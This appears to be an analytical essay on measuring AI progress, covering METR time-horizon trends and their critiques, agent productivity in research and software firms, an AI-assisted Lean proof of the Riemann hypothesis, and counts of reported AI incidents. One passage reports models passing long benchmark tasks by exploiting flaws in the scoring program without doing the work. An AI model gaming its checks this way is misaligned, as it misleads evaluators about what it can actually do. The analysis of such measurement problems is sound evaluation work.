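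The choice of tasks can also change the doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from public software projects, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the difference comes from the benchmark's time labels, which estimate how long each fix would take an engineer who already knows the code. These estimates may be too short for the easier fixes, which would make older models' horizons too short and the growth since then too fast.

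*METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. A developer can increase the computing used for this training many times over in a year while that share is small, but once the share is large, the amount can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

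### The predicted plateau

*METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow but continue, while the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 implies that it will plateau. They present the curve as a competing hypothesis and say that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast, but its predictions can still be tested against later models.

The curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. o3, one of the models released shortly before that date, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be near twice that, or a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was released days after GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the last model in the paper's data, and had already passed four hours when the paper came out. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was uncertain enough that its true horizon could still have been below the ceiling, but Cotra gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3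 to 66 hours, which is entirely above it. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the larger set of tasks, but this can't account for much of the difference, because the models it measured on both sets generally stayed within their earlier margins of error.

Their second model, which multiplies a curve for the base model by a curve for reasoning training, is harder to dismiss because it predicts fast growth up to the middle of 2026. It puts the base model's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. After the second date, the contribution from reasoning can at most double once more, and further growth would need a new technique. METR's measure has recently doubled about every three months, so by the end of 2026 this curve should be visibly below a continuing exponential.

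METR's update of 20 November 2026 is therefore a better test than anything published in the spring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau beginning in June. It doesn't rule out a later one, because only a few months of models have come out since June and anyone can fit an S-curve with a later inflection point to the existing data.

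Ge and colleagues' broader argument, that growth depends on new techniques arriving in time, also still stands. They prove a theorem about a simplified case in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. In that case, growth slows each time a component levels off, so doubling times should lengthen. METR's doubling times have shortened instead, so either no major component has levelled off yet or new ones have more than made up for it.

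### Human time as a measure of difficulty

All of these curves assume that doubling the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, checked this against METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line term log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all the systems, that could bend to fit the data. In a further model, they gave each task its own difficulty and accounted for families of similar tasks and for repeated runs of one system on one task, which tend to succeed or fail together.

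The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The fitted models also predicted results held back from the fitting better than the version of METR's method used for comparison, so the bend isn't just a more flexible curve fitting noise.

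The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Most of that tenfold rise fell within the flat stretch of the curve, so the real gain in those 21 months was smaller than the chart suggests. From o1 to Opus 4.6 the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours, on the part of the curve where each doubling again represents a real increase in difficulty. Correcting for the flat stretch makes the improvement since 2024 look more like an acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian argue that a doubling can't represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the chart, though they don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend publishing the conversion between human time and difficulty alongside the chart.

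METR treats the time a human takes on each task as exactly known, even when it rests on a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If all the human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon rises or falls by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, that would turn a horizon of 12 hours into about 5 or about 28.

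The doubling time still holds because errors of this kind affect old and new models alike. Suppose METR's testers were slow and every task takes half as long as recorded. Every horizon, including GPT-2's, would then be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would be the same. Correcting the error would move the whole line down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues similarly say they are more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

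One correction raises METR's estimates, though the usual suspicion is that they are already too high. On the longer tasks in the original set, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR averages the times from only those. Someone who gave up after six hours would probably have needed longer than the people who finished. When ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, the estimated task times increased and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

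Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that stronger testers may have done the harder tasks, but outsiders can't test this without more data from METR. If it happened, the times for the harder tasks would be too short relative to those for the easier tasks, which would make the newest models' horizons too short and the measured growth too slow. The reanalysis is one person's blog post, with code written almost entirely by AI, so it carries less weight than a reviewed study. However, its code is public, and the stable doubling time agrees with the checks in the 2025 paper.

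Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and used tasks he considers contrived. The first objection matters a great deal for any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and that AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a job that takes a newcomer three hours might take a maintainer 10 to 36 minutes. An employer who took a three-hour horizon to mean three hours of experienced staff time would badly overestimate the model. But if the gap is similar for short and long tasks, it does not change the doubling time.

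Witkin's objection to the tasks is harder to answer. Real work may involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone, and METR's tasks seldom do. Kwa and colleagues tried to test for this by rating their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as novelty or an environment that changes during the job. Models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is fair evidence that the trend isn't limited to tidy tasks. However, even the messiest task could be scored by a program, so the comparison didn't cover work that can't be scored that way.

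### The shortage of long tasks

METR can find a model's horizon only if its test includes tasks the model usually fails. Otherwise many curves fit the results about equally well, and the upper end of the estimate becomes very uncertain. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which is why its 95% interval stretches from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly eleven months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. That is about four times the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

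Lee reports that METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the figure to about 12 within weeks after correcting its analysis. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the larger set, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all tasks in that set as lacking valid human times, compared with roughly 12% in the original set. If the estimates for long tasks were all off by a similar factor, the trend would be distorted more than by the same error across every task, because the error would affect only the newest models and so change the slope.

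Measuring more of these times takes a lot of human work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so testing 20 tasks that each take a month of working time (167 hours) would require more than 13,000 hours. That is over five times the human testing behind the 2025 paper, and many of the attempts would probably fail. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every three or four months, some of the tasks would be too easy for AI by the time the testers finished.

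Cheating creates a different problem. Because a program scores the runs, a model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the program without doing the work. METR then has to decide whether to count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and on long tasks that decision can change the measured horizon more than a new generation of models does. Suppose a model makes 100 runs at 16-hour tasks, of which 50 succeed without cheating, 20 pass by cheating and 30 fail. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the model succeeds half the time and its horizon is 16 hours. If METR leaves them out, the success rate is 50 out of 80, and with the same β of 0.6 as before the horizon is about 29 hours. If METR counts them as successes, the horizon is about 43 hours.

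None of these rules is obviously right for every purpose. Counting cheats as failures measures how much honest work a user would get, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. METR faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not consider its figures for that model robust.

### Beyond tasks that a program can mark

In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tries to address both the shortage of long tasks and the narrowness of the old ones. It evaluated publicly available models on skills relevant to AI research and development, adding more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier sets. Because the human times for the long tasks are again estimates, the update extends the chart's range more than it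 improves its precision.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and called for much more work like this. He said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

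Two tasks are a small sample, and METR's staff are judging work in their own specialty, where their standards may be higher than most employers'. The results also cover only one date, so they don't show how fast models are improving. A model that designs no useful evaluations today could be one year or ten years from designing good ones. But the tasks are relevant to the claim that AI will soon speed up its own development, because choosing what to test and recognising a good argument are large parts of research.

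A plausible reason for the gap between coding and judgment is that reinforcement learning needs a quick, dependable signal of success. A program can test code and check many mathematical answers, but it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right. Epoch AI likewise found the 2024 acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks that are harder to check may not show the same acceleration.

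A horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence about work in other fields. Kwa and colleagues found signs that horizons can differ by a large factor from one field to another. Each field needs its own set of tasks and measurements of how long people take to do them, which the UK's AI Security Institute has begun to collect for hacking. Even good measurements would be relevant to only some kinds of harm. The length of task a model can complete matters a great deal when an agent breaks into a computer over many steps, but very little when a model forges a photograph or invents a court decision in a single reply.

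A horizon measured on test tasks also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary software work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google at minutes, while a projection from benchmark scores gives hours.

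## Benefits in software and mathematics

Naam's figures for real tasks come from two companies whose researchers now hand much of their daily work to coding agents. OpenAI published the more detailed set on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports that, of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

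AI agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 25% of requests to write the software that runs a finished model for its users (inference and serving).

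Better models may not explain all of the rise since March. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. However, OpenAI's September edition of the report describes researchers delegating longer and more high-level work as the year went on. If tasks of a given length also became harder or vaguer, the models improved more than the success rates suggest.

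For the September edition, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcome of each task and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks were probably messier, so the success rate across all the tasks researchers requested may have been lower. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that counted as successes needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team for three months of access. Staff also complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment, and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra.

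### Fifty per cent or eighty

Using a stricter standard of reliability, Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time. That figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google, which released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, is about nine minutes. Projections from benchmark scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times his estimate) and six hours for Google (41 times).

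The same agents can have a 46% success rate on tasks of around three hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, although the first figure sounds much better. Readers can check this with METR's formula for time horizons. The table assumes that tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the bands' geometric midpoints), and the curve for each month passes through OpenAI's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
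|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon on the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon on the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. Two points a month are also too few to determine a curve reliably, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks used to fit it. Still, the table suggests why people can disagree about the pace of progress from the same data. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons had doubled at about the same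 rate.

The choice of success rate explains only part of the gap between benchmarks and real work. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, 60 times Naam's 16 minutes. Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at four hours, so moving from 50% to 80% accounts for a factor of four. That leaves a factor of 15, which grows to 33 when Naam compares OpenAI's agents with the horizon projected for newer models from benchmark scores.

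Some of that remainder may come from measuring different people's working time. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and OpenAI defines a task's length only as the estimated time a human would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, this difference alone would shrink Naam's factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. Naam is aware of this objection, but he puts the difference at tenfold at most, which leaves a larger gap.

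The rest is probably real, since everyday research work often lacks the clear goals and automatic marking of METR's tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of this kind of work, in which agents received the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of computing credit. Kirgis and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, though the pattern resembles what OpenAI's staff said about research judgment.

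None of this settles which success rate matters for benefit. *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues that real tasks often need 95% or more, and that is reasonable where nobody will check the work. Where someone does, an unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose a task would take a person T minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and handing over the task and checking the result takes c minutes. If the person does the task after all when the agent fails, then

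expected time saved = pT − c

An agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks saves an average of 83 minutes per task (pT), before subtracting the time spent checking its work. A researcher who can check the result in half an hour therefore saves 53 minutes per task on average, while one who needs two hours loses 37. A better model can make the agent more useful by succeeding more often or by producing work that is easier to check.

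### From more code to finished software

In most software companies, checking includes code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied how code review changed when companies adopted AI agents. They compared each company before and after adoption, using 300 million work events recorded between 2021 and March 2026 at more than 700 companies with over 700,000 employees in total.

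UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that they found lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which companies completed planned tasks and features showed no statistically significant change. Neither did the size or complexity of those tasks, so companies don't appear to have been building bigger features at the same rate. A small gain could still have gone undetected.

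Much of the extra code was held up in review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average pull request took 10.48 days to get through review, up from 7.03. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each request. The share of employees who did reviews rose by 14%. AI could take over some of this work, and 80% of the companies already had some kind of AI review, but Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) notes that agents wrote only 23% of the review comments. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to ease if AI code improves enough to need less checking. Their data, which end in March, don't yet show that improvement.

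Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study from MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, found a larger gain, but it also shrank between writing code and releasing software. They combined developers' public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of which AI tools the developers used. An earlier version of the study, described in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive*, covered more than 100,000 developers. It found that agents working alongside a developer in real time raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. In the later results, summarised in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by 30%.

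Lines of code are a poor measure of benefit, because an agent can write ten lines where a person would have written two. But the gap between activity and releases doesn't require that the agents' code be bad. It can come from simple arithmetic. If writing code takes a share f of the work behind a release, and agents make that part k times as fast, the number of releases per unit of time rises by a factor of

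1 / (1 − f + f/k)

A 180% increase means k = 2.8. If coding were 36% of the work, the formula would give 1.3, or 30% more releases, even if the new code were as good as the old. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56%, because planning, testing, review and deployment would take as long as before. Chen and Stratton's results suggest that the real limit may be lower, since review became slower. The 36% share is only the value that fits the numbers, and the developers in the study may have spent their time quite differently.

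Some of the gain disappears after release. MIT Sloan reports that downloads have not risen to match the extra releases. People have limited time for new software, so a developer who publishes more may be competing for the same users. Downloads are an incomplete measure, though, because a program that one person writes to automate a dull task at work can be valuable even if nobody else downloads it.

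An older study by Daniotti and colleagues, published in *Science* and summarised by SoylentNews, found a smaller gain in output. It examined more than 30 million GitHub contributions by about 160,000 programmers. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of the Python code from American contributors, yet programmers' productivity had risen by only 3.6%. Most programmers did not yet have capable agents, so the data are a poor guide to the size of today's gain. They are more useful for showing who gained. Experienced programmers accounted for the whole increase, although beginners used AI for a larger share of their code.

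### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of the work of review by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects any proof with an invalid step. Because the check is automatic, an AI system can make many attempts and discard the failures without taking up anyone's time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof 99% of the time. Attempts at a hard problem are rarely independent, so the real odds would be worse, but a success rate too low for most software jobs can be good enough for proofs checked this way.

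The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at every negative even integer. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread among the whole numbers.

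Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read through. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified that the proof is correct. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
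- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
- Lean's kernel and several other proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks guard against a valid proof of the wrong theorem, an error that no kernel can detect. If Alpöge or Claude had written the formal statement, a subtle change might have made the problem easier, but Mathlib's version was older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added that statement to Mathlib.

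Someone can also cheat in Lean by declaring a convenient assumption as an axiom. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the library's five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not broader versions.

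The evidence that the hypothesis is true is therefore very strong, and it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, which had sold shares to the public that week. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from before AI, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

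It is harder to establish how much of the achievement belongs to Claude, because the main evidence is Alpöge's own account. He says he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the note he published with the proof, in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". By his account, he recognised a promising approach, which takes the kind of judgment that OpenAI's researchers found lacking in their agents.

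Mathematicians are now certain of the result, but James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford who was thrilled by it, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The blogger Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier to understand. The direct benefit is that many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis are now unconditional. The indirect benefit, new methods that people can use elsewhere, will take longer to judge.

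AI may also have sped up the result by less than the 167-year wait suggests. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If it is correct, people would have had a proof at about the same time without AI.

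Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose still create a backlog much like the one in code review. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, many of them with formal versions. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* singles out a result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the real part of a zero never exceeds some fixed number below 1. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. These are only about 2% of the collection, but someone had to find the errors. Lean would have rejected a formal proof with the same mistake.

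Formal checking can't remove the bottleneck in most other work. People can agree on the exact statement of a theorem before anyone proves it, but a company often learns what it wanted from software only after customers have used it. Programmers can formally verify some properties of a program, such as that it never reads memory it shouldn't, but they can't formally verify that people will find it useful.

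### Young workers in exposed jobs

If agents write more of the code and people spend more time checking it, this may hurt beginners, who used to learn the trade by writing simple code. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

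The 19% figure compares employment in two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them to AI. A gap can open because one group shrinks or because the other grows faster. If peers' employment rose by 23% while that of young people in exposed jobs didn't change, the gap would also be 19%. Reduced hiring could also produce the gap without any layoffs, though it would still hurt people looking for a first job.

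The gap also doesn't show by itself that AI is the cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and employers who cut back usually start by hiring fewer beginners. Software jobs are also among the most exposed to AI, so when exposed occupations are compared with others, a slump in the technology industry can look like an effect of AI.

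Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment at software companies that adopted AI tools. This is evidence against large overall job losses, at least up to March 2026, in the industry where agents have spread furthest. It is compatible with the finding about young workers, because a company can keep the same number of staff while hiring fewer graduates and more experienced reviewers. Companies may have a reason to do so, since Daniotti and colleagues found that only experienced programmers became more productive with AI. A more direct test would track employment by age at companies that adopted agents at different times, and check whether the youngest group shrank after each company adopted them.

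## Counts of reported AI incidents

Two public records collect reports of individual AI incidents. They are meant to cover every kind of harm, from wrongful arrests to fake investment adverts, whereas employment figures can show only one. Both records have grown by about half each year, and people often cite that growth as evidence that AI's harms are rising along with its capability.

### Two ways to compile a record

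The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and human editors decide whether an AI system played a large enough part for it to be included. They merge all reports of one event into a single entry. A long-running episode counts as one incident, along with any lawsuits and investigations that follow. The database also includes near misses, such as a 2026 entry about a sepsis alert, reportedly generated by AI, that could have led to the wrong treatment for a dialysis patient if clinicians hadn't stepped in. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, uses the database as its main source on incidents because its records are reliable and stable. The report also warns that editing by hand is slow and that coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases.

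The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other record, which is almost entirely automated. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the groups that seem to have nothing to do with AI harm, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, or hazards, in which it could plausibly lead to harm. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Finally, another model checks whether the event belongs with any of the ten most similar entries already in the monitor.

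### Growth since 2022

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) compiles three years of the AI Index's figures from the database. The OECD's figures are monthly averages.

| Year | AI Incident Database, incidents in the year | Growth factor | OECD monitor, monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | 92 |
| 2023 | 149 | | |
| 2024 | 233 | 1.56 | |
| 2025 | 362 | 1.55 | 324 |

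At that pace the database's count doubles every 19 months. The OECD's average grew 3.5-fold in three years, doubling every 20 months. The two records use very different methods, so their agreement suggests that the growth isn't just a result of how one team edits its record. But both depend on the press, so any error caused by changes in news coverage would affect both.

The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret because they are based on when incidents were entered in the AI Incident Database, and editors often add old cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 109 entries added from February to April, about 36 a month, but nine of the first 25 describe events from 2024 or 2025. The database had added just over 30 a month in June and July 2025, so the pace of new entries rose by no more than about a fifth.

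The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counted 435 incidents in January 2026, a record at the time, and its six-month average was 326. On 3 December it listed about 19,565 entries, up from about 19,438 five days earlier. That is 25 a day, or roughly 760 a month, but this total includes hazards, which the January figures exclude. Of the 17 newest entries on 3 December, nine were hazards, mostly warnings or forecasts such as Elon Musk's remark that AI could lead to human extinction. If the other eight are typical, the monitor was adding about 360 incidents a month, slightly above the six-month average reported in January. Seventeen entries are far too few for a reliable split, but they show how easily someone could mistake the inclusion of hazards for a more than doubling of incidents since January.

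### Why incidents and time horizons don't compare

METR's time horizon has grown by a factor of 3.4 to 17 a year, depending on the starting date, while reported incidents have grown by a factor of about 1.55 a year. These rates don't by themselves show that harm is growing much more slowly than capability.

The two numbers measure different things in different units. A time horizon describes what the best model can do in a test. The incident count adds up events involving every AI system in use, most of them far from the frontier and some of them, such as facial recognition and driverless cars, with no time horizon at all. There is also no reason to expect that doubling the length of task a model can complete should double the number of incidents. If I is the yearly number of incidents and h is the horizon, the link could just as well be

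I = c · hᵏ

where c and k are constants. With yearly growth factors of 1.55 for I and 3.4 for h, k is log 1.55 / log 3.4, or about 0.36. If the horizon grows 17-fold a year, k is about 0.15. Either value would "explain" the incident count perfectly, but one can calculate such an exponent for any two quantities that grow exponentially, whether or not one affects the other.

Three yearly totals are also too few to distinguish exponential growth from the early part of an S-curve.

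### Incidents per user

Use of AI has grown as well, so a rising count doesn't mean each use has become more dangerous. A fairer measure would divide incidents by the amount of use, but nobody publishes total use across all AI systems. OpenAI has occasionally announced ChatGPT's number of weekly users, which can serve as a proxy.

| User figure from | Weekly ChatGPT users | Incidents that year | Incidents per million weekly users |
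|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | 149 | 1.49 |
| December 2024 | 300 million | 233 | 0.78 |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 362 | 0.45 |

While incidents rose 2.4-fold, incidents per user fell by 70%. If people also used ChatGPT more often, the fall per use was even larger.

This doesn't establish that AI became safer. The number of harmful uses is N × p, the number of uses times the harm rate, and the database records only some of them. If r is the share that it records, the reported count R is

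R = r × N × p

From 2024 to 2025, R grew by a factor of 1.55. If N grew as fast as ChatGPT's users, by a factor of 2.67, then r × p must have fallen to 58% of its earlier value. The harm rate may have fallen by 42%, or it may have stayed the same while the database recorded a smaller share of harmful uses. The second explanation is quite plausible, because editors have limited time and journalists seldom cover further victims of a familiar scam.

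The number of ChatGPT users is also a poor denominator for incident counts. Many entries concern other systems, and one person with a video generator can show a fraudulent advert to millions of people who have never used AI. For those victims, the number of adverts they see would be a better denominator.

In a business survey that the AI Index ran with McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The survey doesn't depend on journalists, so it is useful evidence that the share of companies with AI incidents did not grow as AI spread. However, it covers only harms that managers noticed and were willing to report, and few managers would know about a stranger who used AI to defraud someone.

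A third denominator is the volume of AI news. The OECD states on the monitor's front page that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The abstract of a January 2026 talk on its data, posted on the conference site Underline, describes the share as stable. The OECD says the monitor analyses about 1,000 AI events a day, of which around 10 are incidents or hazards. If AI events doubled to 2,000 a day and incidents and hazards rose by 50% to 15, their share would still fall from 1% to 0.75%.

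A fall in incidents' share of AI news is evidence against the idea that the count grew because journalists became more interested in AI's harms than in the rest of AI. But the share doesn't measure risk, because AI news also includes product launches, stock prices and election promises. Coverage of a stock-market boom in AI companies would lower the share without making anyone safer.

Williams and Scurrell interpret rising incident counts as evidence of a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the ability to assure safety. The counts alone can't support that conclusion, because incidents also increase when use grows and safeguards stay equally effective.

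### What reaches the record

Undercounting distorts a growth rate only if the share of incidents recorded changes. If the database records 1% of all incidents every year, its growth rate is correct. But if that share rises from 1% to 1.55%, the count grows by 55% even if harm doesn't increase.

Part of the recorded growth probably came from increased attention. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME report (Booth, 2026), quotes Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, as attributing some of the rise to closer media scrutiny. An analysis of incident journalism on the database's website adds that political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes can affect which events outlets report.

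Other harms never reach a newspaper. A person whose job application an algorithm rejected may not know that AI was involved, and a victim of blackmail may want to keep it secret. Companies seldom report incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies had reported only 33 in their filings. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to notify the authorities of only the most serious incidents. If harm is moving from public posts into private conversations with chatbots, the share that gets recorded could be falling, and the counts would then understate the growth.

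The counts also depend on where the database's editors look. In early 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for cases the database had missed. Nine of the 22 scam entries in the next batch came from Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Kosovo, and several were about videos from 2023 or 2024. These are real additions to the record, but they reflect where Atherton searched more than when the scams increased. RockCyber, a consultancy's blog, cites an earlier analysis that attributed a dip in 2022 to limited collection. If so, the low count that year exaggerates the growth that followed.

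Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that late additions keep changing past totals. If editors found 30 more cases from 2024 and no more from 2025, the growth factor between those years would drop from 1.55 to 1.38. Late additions could also raise the growth factor, because editors have had the least time to add cases from the newest year.

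Duplicates are a bigger problem in the OECD monitor. It attaches articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. On 2 December 2026, for example, the monitor added an incident about a Croatian novelist whose work was among the pirated books Anthropic used for training, a case that had already led to a $1.5 billion settlement. A case that returns to the news with each hearing or new claimant could therefore be counted several times.

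In November 2024, the OECD also switched its classifier from older machine-learning techniques to language models. It has been relabelling earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, some of the difference between 2022 and 2025 may come from the switch.

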